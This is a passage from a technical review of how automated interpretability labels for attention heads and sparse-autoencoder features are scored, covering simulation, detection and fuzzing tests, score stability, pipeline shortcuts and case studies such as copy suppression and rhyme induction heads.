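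Llama Scope can't fill the gap, because He and colleagues rated labels only for residual stream features. They took 128 features from each of six SAEs and showed GPT-4o the 20 texts that activated each feature most. GPT-4o wrote a description and rated the feature from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). The team checked some of the features by hand and found about 10 per cent uninterpretable. The ratings aren't simulation scores, because GPT-4o didn't have to predict activations, and they are little evidence about weaker activations.

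### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. It also tends to favor labels that are too broad. *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* (Juang, Paulo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" would predict activation on every "stop" and could still get a high correlation.

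For instance, suppose "stop" appears five times in 100 tokens, and three of these follow "don't" or "won't". If we treat each activation as 1 or 0, the broad label has a correlation of 0.77 even though two of its five positive predictions are wrong. The score would be higher on a test set of texts that strongly activate the feature, because those texts contain few other uses of "stop".

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues (2024) use two easier tests, in which the scorer only has to answer yes or no.

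| Method | What the scorer sees | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a text | How active is the feature on each token? |
| Detection | The label and a text | Does any part of the text fit the label? |
| Fuzzing | The label and a text with some tokens marked | Do the marked tokens fit the label? |

We can score the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of true positive and true negative rates that Neo and colleagues describe. Detection needs fewer examples in the prompt than simulation and produces much less text, so smaller and faster models can do it reliably.

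Detection doesn't test where in the text a feature is active. For example, if a feature is active throughout questions that start with "Which", the labels "inside a question that starts with 'Which'" and "the question mark after a 'Which' question" would get about the same detection score, because both fit the same sentences. Fuzzing can separate them, because the marked tokens will mostly be words inside the question.

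For attention features, even fuzzing marks only the position where the feature is active, but a label can also make a claim about the source, such as "copies a digit from earlier in the text". To test this claim, we could mark the source tokens that contribute most and check whether they fit that part of the label.

### When a feature is active and what it causes

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test whether a label describes when a feature is active, but not what the feature does to the model's output. OpenAI illustrates this with a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the next word start with a capital letter or keep a count of sentences, and the label "activates on full stops" would score perfectly in either case.

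A scorer that predicts only whether a head is active could give the label "handles names that appeared earlier" a high score for both name movers and negative name movers, even though they have opposite effects on the logits.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. The observational test checked whether a neuron activates on every text that refers to the labeled concept and on no others. The intervention test checked whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model uses the concept in producing its output. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates in the first test and "little to no causal efficacy" in the second.

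We therefore can't treat a high simulation score as evidence of an effect. The neurons may still do something, because a concept may be spread over many neurons, or other neurons may compensate, as other heads do when researchers ablate some.

In an output-side test, we increase a feature's activation while the model writes, then check whether the text changes as the label predicts. If the label is "promotes month names", the text should contain more month names than when we amplify another feature by the same amount. To automate the test, we can give a language model the label and several sets of texts and ask which set the label fits.

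Interventions are much less common than simulation. In Feldhus and Kopf's table of evaluation methods, only three studies use them, while ten use the correlation between simulated and true activations. (The ten include Llama Scope, which in fact used ratings.) One of the three, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025), tests whether descriptions of neurons and SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small match both when a feature is active and how it affects the output. The input measure is a difference in mean activation, which should be large if the description picks out texts on which the feature is active. The output measure comes from steering, which means changing the feature's activation and looking at what the model writes. Both measures are needed because a description can be right about when a feature is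 active and wrong about its effect, or the reverse.

Output-side tests have their own weaknesses. Researchers may have to amplify a feature far beyond its normal range to get a visible change, and the model may then behave in ways it never does on ordinary text. A head that works mainly by changing where later heads attend may also produce no recognizable change in the model's output text.

Predicting a head's logit contribution on ordinary text tests the direction of the head's effect without an intervention. But it covers only the direct effect, so the label still needs an intervention test.

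### How stable are the scores?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a label's score would stay the same if someone else ran the scoring. They studied SAE features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 active features in each experiment. They changed the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the labels. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

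They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance of one feature's score across repeats is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues count that as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

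| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The simulation scores were stable when only a label's wording changed, but they varied so much between random draws of examples that they were useless for comparing features. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing scores changed a lot even when a label was reworded without changing its meaning. A fourth measure, purity, was as sensitive to the draw as simulation was.

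Some of the variation in scores between text collections may reflect real differences, since a feature can have one role in program code and another in encyclopedia articles. But the scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two general collections where we would expect a feature to have similar roles.

Average scores hide this problem. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across the four collections, and the mean detection score between 0.66 and 0.69, even as individual features changed rank. The random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores on that model, and SAE design for less than 7 per cent. A comparison such as Rajamanoharan and colleagues' ranking of sites is safer than a claim about one feature because it averages over thousands of features, but it still depends on a single pipeline.

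A single score is therefore not enough to accept or reject a head's label. Averaging over several draws helps if the score contains some stable information. With $n$ independent draws, the reliability of the average is

$$\frac{n \cdot \text{ICC}}{1+(n-1)\cdot \text{ICC}} .$$

For detection on Pythia-160M, the ICC for one draw is 0.18, so we would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75. For simulation, the ICC estimate is too close to zero to tell whether any practical number of draws would be enough. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that labels from different runs could be very similar in meaning and still get very different scores, so checking that the labels agree doesn't replace repeating the scoring.

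### Scoring well without reading the label

A scorer can also use clues in the test's design to get the right answer. Chen looked for such shortcuts in four public pipelines, including Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features with their labels and scores. The main sample covers 500 random features from a residual stream SAE for GPT-2 small. These are not attention-output features, but the same kind of software can score both.

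Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests use 17-token excerpts cut around the token where the feature is most active. In 91 per cent of the excerpts with an active feature, that token is the ninth, the middle one. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

The rule's exact score is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on the negative examples were instead in random places, the rule would score 0.880, still above the language models. A second rule, which counts the marks, scored 0.969. It works because negative examples have 3.6 marks on average and positive ones 1.9, and it doesn't depend on where the marks on the negative examples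 are.

Simulation has a different shortcut. Bills and colleagues tested each label on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron, so a simulator can get a fairly high correlation just by telling the two groups apart. The four true activations in the first example were 0, 0, 8 and 2. If a second text has four activations of 0, predicting 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.47, even though the predictions don't distinguish between tokens within a text.

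On the 400 neurons in Chen's sample, predicting each text's true average activation for every token in it scores 0.288, above GPT-4's 0.160. The published files list the five most activating texts first, and predicting 1 for those five and 0 for the rest scores 0.227. GPT-4 was not given this order, so it can't have used it.

Chen didn't find that language models exploit the shortcuts in general. In a few fuzzing examples, checking for a mark in the middle gave the wrong answer, because the feature was active with no mark there or inactive with one. Three models each had 16 such examples and answered 14 or 15 of them correctly. The evidence is less clear on whether the models use the number of marks.

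Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, to simulate 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on ordinary web text cut at random places. The average score fell from 0.478 on the excerpts to 0.331 on the web text. The shortcuts may not account for the whole drop, because the two sets of text also differed in length and in the share of inactive examples. The two rankings of features were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so Chen did not show that the shortcuts change which features score best.

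The web text makes a better test. Jev's average dropped from 0.331 to 0.013 when it was given another feature's label, and the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Most of Jev's score must therefore come from reading the label. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with the wrong ones.

Chen recommends several changes:

- Report the best score that a rule can get without reading the label next to the simulator's score.
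- Cut excerpts at random places, so that the active token can be anywhere.
- Give negative examples in fuzzing the same numbers and positions of marks as positive ones. Chen derives this fix but hasn't tested it.
- Report separately how well the simulator ranks tokens within a text. On the web text, this accounted for 0.285 of Jev's 0.331.

When we recalculate activations on an excerpt, we also need to keep the beginning-of-text marker. Chen's recalculated activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's when the marker was present, but only 0.08 without it. The first token acts as an attention sink and has an unusually large residual stream vector. Without the marker, the first token is an ordinary word, so the SAE would receive this large vector as if it represented that word.

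Excerpt length probably matters more for attention features. A head may respond to a token 50 positions back, which a 17-token excerpt would leave out. The simulator would then fail even with a perfect label. Excerpts for a head should be long enough to include the source tokens that contribute most.

Test texts also have to be new to the label's writer. Chen found that in the current version of delphi, the open-source scoring software from Paulo and colleagues' group, the writer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

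### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Even a well-built test can fail if the simulator can already predict the answers without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a biography, rather than explanations of attention heads. The simulator reads an explanation of how the classifier works and predicts its answers on new texts.

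They chose test texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the rest. A simulator that always gave the correct answer would therefore score 0.5. But simulators given only the task and the class names, with no explanation, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. Presumably the same texts are hard for both the language model and the classifier.

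Adding explanations helped only a little for three of the four simulators, and those three agreed with one another on about 85 per cent of their predictions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern was reversed. Explanations of very different quality could also get the same score. For the professions dentist, physician and surgeon, two methods each averaged 0.712, although one described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" and the other with "Dentistry" and "teeth".

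Poché and colleagues think the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves, although they say this doesn't prove the simulators didn't use the explanations. The explanations made the clearest difference on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where solving the task directly is harder.

When the class names are hidden, so that the simulator has to choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1", an explanation can score well just by revealing which class is which. Poché and colleagues showed this with an "explanation" that only names the predicted class, which beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such a baseline and using more test texts that the classifier gets wrong.

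A simulator could bypass a head's label in a similar way. When asked to predict how much a head raises the logit of the next token, a strong language model can guess that token from the text and predict a large contribution wherever the token is obvious. It might then score well on any head that helps with common predictions. The test texts should therefore include some where the next token is obvious but the head contributes little.

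We can also run the simulator with no label, and with the label of another head in the same layer. For a head that copies names, the simulator might score 0.40 with the head's own label, 0.30 with no label and 0.32 with the other head's label. The head's own label then adds at most 0.10. That gain, averaged over several draws of text, measures the label better than the raw score of 0.40.

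## Whether output-based labels avoid the errors of attention patterns

An attention pattern can mislead in five ways. A large weight may fall on a position that contributes almost nothing, the pattern doesn't show what the head writes, the attended position may store information other than its own token, narrow prompts can hide some of a head's roles, and different patterns can lead to the same prediction. Output-based labels remove some of these errors but only reduce others. They also tend to leave out the condition under which the head writes, which is sometimes the most distinctive thing about it.

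### The five errors

Output-based labels avoid mistaking a large attention weight for a large contribution. When we split a head's output by source position, each term is the attention weight times the vector the head writes from that position, so a weight of 0.8 on a tiny vector contributes little. He and colleagues use the same kind of product, which they call the z pattern, to describe the units of Lorsa, their replacement for an attention layer. The product is also safer than a rule that ignores attention sinks, because some Lorsa units in Pythia-160M are most active when they attend to the first token, which presumably contributes something to them.

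An attention pattern doesn't show what a head writes, so a label based on the pattern can be wrong about the head's effect. Output-based labels remove this error too for heads that act directly on the logits. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends to names much as the name movers do, but it lowers their logits. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) collected cases from ordinary web text in which this head attended strongly to a token, and in 78 per cent of them that token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. For heads that write information for later layers, output-based labels only reduce the error, because the tokens such a head promotes can be meaningless and a feature's description may cover when it is active but not what it causes.

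Output-based labels also carry a smaller risk of confusing the attended token with the information at its position. A label such as "promotes the names of months" describes only the output, but adding "copied from earlier in the text" brings the risk back. A split by source position can show that a contribution came from the position of "a", yet an earlier head may have put the relevant information there. Elhelo and Geva's labels are more exposed to this error because they compute their score matrix as if each position held only its own token. To find out what a head read, we have to split the vector at the source into features as well.

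Labeling heads by their outputs only partly solves the problem of hidden roles, which comes mainly from the choice of text. An SAE trained on general text can assign separate features to two roles, as it did for head 10.2 of GPT-2 small. But a label based on outputs for trivia questions doesn't show what the head does in program code. Attention patterns from a broad sample of text can also reveal several roles. Output features can also cause the opposite error by making one role look like several.

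Alternative attention patterns are less of a problem for output-based labels than for labels based on the patterns themselves. If a text mentions "Mary" twice, a head could attend to either mention and write nearly the same vector, so the label would be the same. A similar ambiguity remains between heads, because self-repair shows that different sets of heads can support the same prediction. A correct label for what one head wrote therefore doesn't establish that the prediction depended on it.

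### The missing condition

"Copies the token it attends to" is a correct label for most induction heads, but it doesn't specify which token the head will attend to. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 small both promote the token that induction predicts, but differ in how long a match they need. Kissane and colleagues list the QK circuits among the things their work doesn't explain. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, that attention-output features don't help explain how attention patterns form.

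We can guess what makes a feature activate from the texts that activate it, as with the "board" induction feature, but the guess may be too broad or too narrow. To check it, we have to examine the query and key weights or vary the text.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study where four attention heads attend and what they write. For any pair of positions, the tool splits the attention score into pairs of query and key features. It also splits what the head writes into pairs, each with a value feature that the head reads at the source and an output feature that it writes at the destination.

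One head performs induction on rhymes. In a poem, it attends from the second token of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". Ordinary induction would need an earlier "gleam", and there isn't one. The largest contribution to the attention score came from a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. The head's output is the same as in ordinary induction. It reads "the current token is a newline" and writes "say a newline".

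An output-based label would therefore miss the only unusual thing about this head, the rhyme, and make it look like any other induction head. The induction score, the usual pattern-based measure, misses the rhyme too, because it counts only exact token matches. Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

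The second case is the head that links line breaks, the pieces of split years and the pieces of long words. Researchers already knew it as a line-width head because it helps compute the width of a line, along with heads that count characters. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so in 1776 the head attends from "776" to "1".

Attention patterns on a broad sample of text were enough to reveal these roles. Luger and colleagues then took the token pairs for which the head wrote the longest vectors and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each fell into separate clusters for the three roles, so an output-based method should be able to tell the roles apart. Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, not a test. They would find it more convincing to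 split the head into three heads with one role each and reproduce the original output.

The exact condition for the year role was harder to find. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Both the attention patterns and the feature attributions had suggested that the head links the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999, so neither kind of label would have included this limit without the experiment.

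The third head helps answer multiple-choice questions by copying content that earlier layers have marked as relevant. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, the OV circuit always copied. The QK circuit matched a mark of relevance, such as a "correct answer" feature, with a sign that the model was about to produce that kind of content. The marks differed from task to task.

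To see whether these marks belong together, Luger and colleagues projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights. The features that landed closest to it were other marks of relevant content. These features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them close together. When they ran the same test on a year feature of the line-width head, they found only other features about years.

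This supports the view that the answer-selection head has one role, though the evidence comes from a handful of examples. Luger and colleagues say they don't have a hypothesis precise enough to validate. With a good description in words, they could check every example against it and notice exceptions. "Copies relevant content" is hard to test because we can call almost any copied content relevant afterwards. "Copies what it attends to" is easier to test, but leaves out what distinguishes this head from other copying heads.

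The last head attends mostly between places, people and teams. It attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net, which suggests that it doesn't simply link teams to their players. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities. They call this same-set suppression.

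The effect comes from the query and key weights. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a mean cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's projections, the similarity between the country's query and its own cities' keys is −0.47, while the similarity to the keys of other countries' cities is +0.01. The head therefore seems to lower attention scores for a country's own cities more than it raises them for other cities.

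The same head also attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an ordinary "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambia features at "a". The later head read those features as part of its key.

Luger and colleagues tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other place names. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The much lower values for Zambia and Lusaka support same-set suppression, but the gap between 0.87 and 0.27 suggests that something more specific to Ivory Coast also matters.

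Luger and colleagues say they understand this head only partly, since many of its strongest examples don't clearly fit the rule. Their account also covers only where the head attends, so we would still need to examine what it writes before giving it an output-based label.

### One output direction per feature

An attention-output SAE gives each feature one output direction, but a head can write along many. Suppose a head copies whatever it attends to, and writes (1, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "fox". No single direction represents copying, so the SAE has to learn three features. Someone reading those features would see three words and have to work out that the head copies.

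Luger and colleagues object to attention-output SAEs and similar methods for this reason. They argue that these methods split behaviors such as copying or continuing a sequence into many features, when each behavior might make more sense as a single feature. The hundreds of induction features that Kissane and colleagues found, each for a different next token, fit this description. Lorsa has the same problem, because each of its units also writes along one direction. For example, He and colleagues list separate units for induction on "ve", on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian text.

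Such features are still useful because they can separate the roles of a polysemantic head, as with head 10.2, and capture what several heads write together, as with the "Which" question feature. Luger and colleagues accept both points in principle. A feature's label is also easier to score than a label for a whole vector.

It's also unclear how many directions a better feature should have. Jermyn and colleagues studied this with multi-token transcoders, which learn features that carry information from one position to another. Each feature uses a fixed mixture of a layer's attention patterns, so features with the same mixture share an attention pattern and differ only in the information they carry. The researchers therefore grouped the features by mixture. If simple associations needed one direction and copying needed many, we might expect many small groups and a few large ones.

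Instead, the group sizes followed a smooth power law, even when Jermyn and colleagues changed the number of groups by several orders of magnitude. An SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers gave a similar result. Some forms of copying may therefore carry a large part of the residual stream and others only a small part, with no natural boundary between them.

The same experiments suggest a way to repair some of the splitting. Several induction features often had nearly identical mixtures of heads, so we can group features by their mixtures and write one label for each group. For example, the label "copies the next token in a repeated sequence" would cover a list of token-specific features. A head's label would then depend less on which ten features happen to have the highest shares, though this doesn't settle where one group should end and the next begin.

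### Methods that also explain the pattern

Several methods try to explain more than the output.

| Method | What it shows about the output | What it shows about the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | One direction per feature | Texts on which the feature is active |
| Multi-token transcoder | One direction per feature | Which source and destination positions the feature connects, but not why the model attends there |
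| Query-key feature attribution | How much each head contributes when one feature affects another | Which pairs of features raise or lower the attention score |
| Lorsa | One direction per unit | An attention pattern learned by the replacement, whose query and key weights several units share |

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, apply query-key feature attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They use SAEs to describe the residual stream at the destination $i$ and the source $j$ as sums of features. If feature $m$ has direction $v_m$ and activation $a_m$, the attention score becomes

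$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\,a_n(j)\; v_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_n + \text{terms for biases and SAE errors}.$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one query feature paired with one key feature. Positive terms increase the head's attention to the source, and negative terms reduce it.

In one example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Analysis of the outputs shows that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why it copied that word. The query-key attributions show that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the input that selected heads used to compute their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for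 aunts instead.

This result required changing about 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads cut that number by more than half. This suggests that other heads compensate by attending to "Sally" when the changed heads stop, so self-repair can complicate tests of a head's condition as well as tests of its output.

A condition may also have several parts. When the aunt's name is "Mary Sue" and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", one contribution comes from matching "Mary" with the token that followed it before, and another from matching features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues found no strong contributions from mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt. A label that mentions only one match would be incomplete.

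The clearest case for explaining the attention pattern comes from a question about whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if we replace "yellow" with "red". In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from the word "banana", and differences between the source features don't clearly explain the different answers. However, different heads carry the information in each case. Kamath and colleagues call one set concordance heads and the other discordance heads.

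The match between "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reverses both effects. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted between the two sets of heads and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Labeling a discordance head "writes that a statement is wrong" would leave out how the head distinguishes wrong statements from right ones.

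*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers some independent support for the approach by tracing how a model retrained to use sparse attention finds the opposite of "large". Five pairs of keys and queries in late layers accounted for 80 per cent of the attribution from features for "large" to the logit for "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, which agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for antonyms. A similar analysis of the ordinary dense model found a much more complicated circuit, so explanations of dense models may leave out more.

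Query-key attribution explains attention scores, but not the competition between sources in the softmax, as when adding "Montreal" to a text reduces the attention to "Vancouver". Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing positions by hand, but have no automatic way to find the important ones.

Joining the two halves of a label also requires care because they may depend on different features. Friedman and colleagues assumed in their rules that a feature that contributes to the output also affects where the head attends, but they warn that this isn't always true. In the Zambia example, the features that attracted attention to "a" may not be the ones the head copied from it.

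Lorsa learns the output and the condition together. Each unit computes its own attention pattern $A_{ij}$ and has an activation

$$z_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j),$$

where $w_v$ is the one direction that the unit reads. It then writes $z_i w_o$, where $w_o$ is its one output direction. An SAE reads the attention output after the model has computed it, whereas Lorsa has to predict that output from the residual stream at all the available positions.

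For a unit that predicts "you" by induction, He and colleagues could describe both where it attends and what it writes. The unit attends from a word such as "thank" to an earlier "you" that followed the same word, reads features for "you" or "your", and writes a feature that promotes "you". In Llama-3.1-8B, they found six units that retrieve the numbers in "36+62=". Of the three that respond to the first number, one is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for last digits from 4 to 6, and the third for last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 activates all three.

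Including the attention pattern didn't clearly make the units easier to label. He et al. scored 100 Lorsa units and 100 SAE features for each comparison in Pythia-160M, using either their strongest activations or their sources. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers, either because the units have more roles there or because the scoring model handles distant context poorly.

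Lorsa's patterns also belong to a replacement for the attention layer, so they may not explain why the original heads attend where they do. He et al. found that performance dropped when they gave the query and key weights fewer dimensions. Jermyn et al. had a related difficulty when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from features with one query direction and one key direction each. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match to the original patterns, and adding more didn't improve it. The conditions under which a head attends may be harder to break into single directions than the head's outputs.

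Newer methods look for small subspaces instead of pairs of SAE features. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method for finding readable subspaces shared by queries and keys without training an SAE or a probe. In language models, the method found subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, which links an item to its properties.

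### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues' label for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small includes a condition and an output. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again (the condition). The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit (the output), which leaves more probability for "war".

They first tested the two halves using the head's weights. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, when the head attends only to a given token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. To test the condition, they used the unembedding direction of a predicted token as the query. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the best-matching key belonged to the same token.

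Next, they removed everything the head does that the label doesn't cover and measured how much of the head's effect remained on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data.

1. Split the head's output by source position. From each source, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the source token itself.
2. Keep the contributions from the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the destination. Replace the contributions from all other sources with averages.
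3. Measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. Compare this with the divergence after mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{label}}}{D_{\text{ablation}}} .$$

The figure of 76.9 per cent for copy suppression comes from this measure. The figure was 81.1 per cent when only the output was restricted, and 95.2 per cent when only the sources were. In the 1 per cent of the text where ablating the head had the largest effect, the full account explained 88.1 per cent.

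The 95.2 per cent figure probably overstates how well the condition is understood. The test keeps the head's real attention weights for the remaining sources, so it doesn't check whether the label predicts how strongly the head attends. McDougall and colleagues say they don't explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is. When they restricted the queries more strictly, to the directions of predicted tokens, they recovered less of the effect.

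McDougall and colleagues' study is still a better example of how to label heads than most because it tests one description, copy suppression, across ordinary text. That description also replaces labels that were too narrow. It explains both why the head had looked like a negative name mover on sentences about people and why it works against induction on repeated random tokens. The study also found signs of similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models, but it didn't establish how those heads work.

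### Comparing the two kinds of label directly

No study since 2025 seems to have written both pattern-based and output-based labels for the same heads and tested them against each other, though the search was limited. Gema and colleagues came close by choosing retrieval heads by attention weight and by logit contribution, but they compared rankings of heads, not labels. Katzy and colleagues describe head functions and attention patterns as complementary views of the same circuits. Labeling the same heads both ways could test how much each view adds.

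1. Take all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which has public attention-output SAEs and several well-studied heads. Repeat the experiment on a larger model.
2. Use the same broad sample of text for every head. Ask one language model to write three labels of equal length for each head, based on its attention patterns, its outputs, or both.
3. On new text, ask a simulator to use each label to predict the head's attention weights and its contributions to a few logits or features. Choose these targets in advance and use them for all three labels. Every label has to face both tests, since a pattern-based label has an obvious advantage in predicting patterns.
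4. Change one word in the text and ask whether the head's contribution will rise or fall. This is a fairer comparison, because the answer depends on both where the head attends and what it writes.
5. Repeat the tests with no label, with another head's label and with several random draws of text.

Reporting some cases separately would help, because average scores might hide the most useful results. Name mover 9.9 and head 10.7 attend to similar tokens but have opposite effects on the logits, which should favor output-based labels. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 write similar things under different conditions, which should favor labels that include the attention pattern. Positions with large attention weights but small contributions would test whether the writer of a pattern-based label can learn to ignore attention sinks.

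If the case studies are typical, labels based on both kinds of evidence should do best when a word changes. If they do no better than labels based on outputs alone, either the condition matters less on ordinary text than in the case studies, or the language model that writes the labels can't yet describe it well enough.
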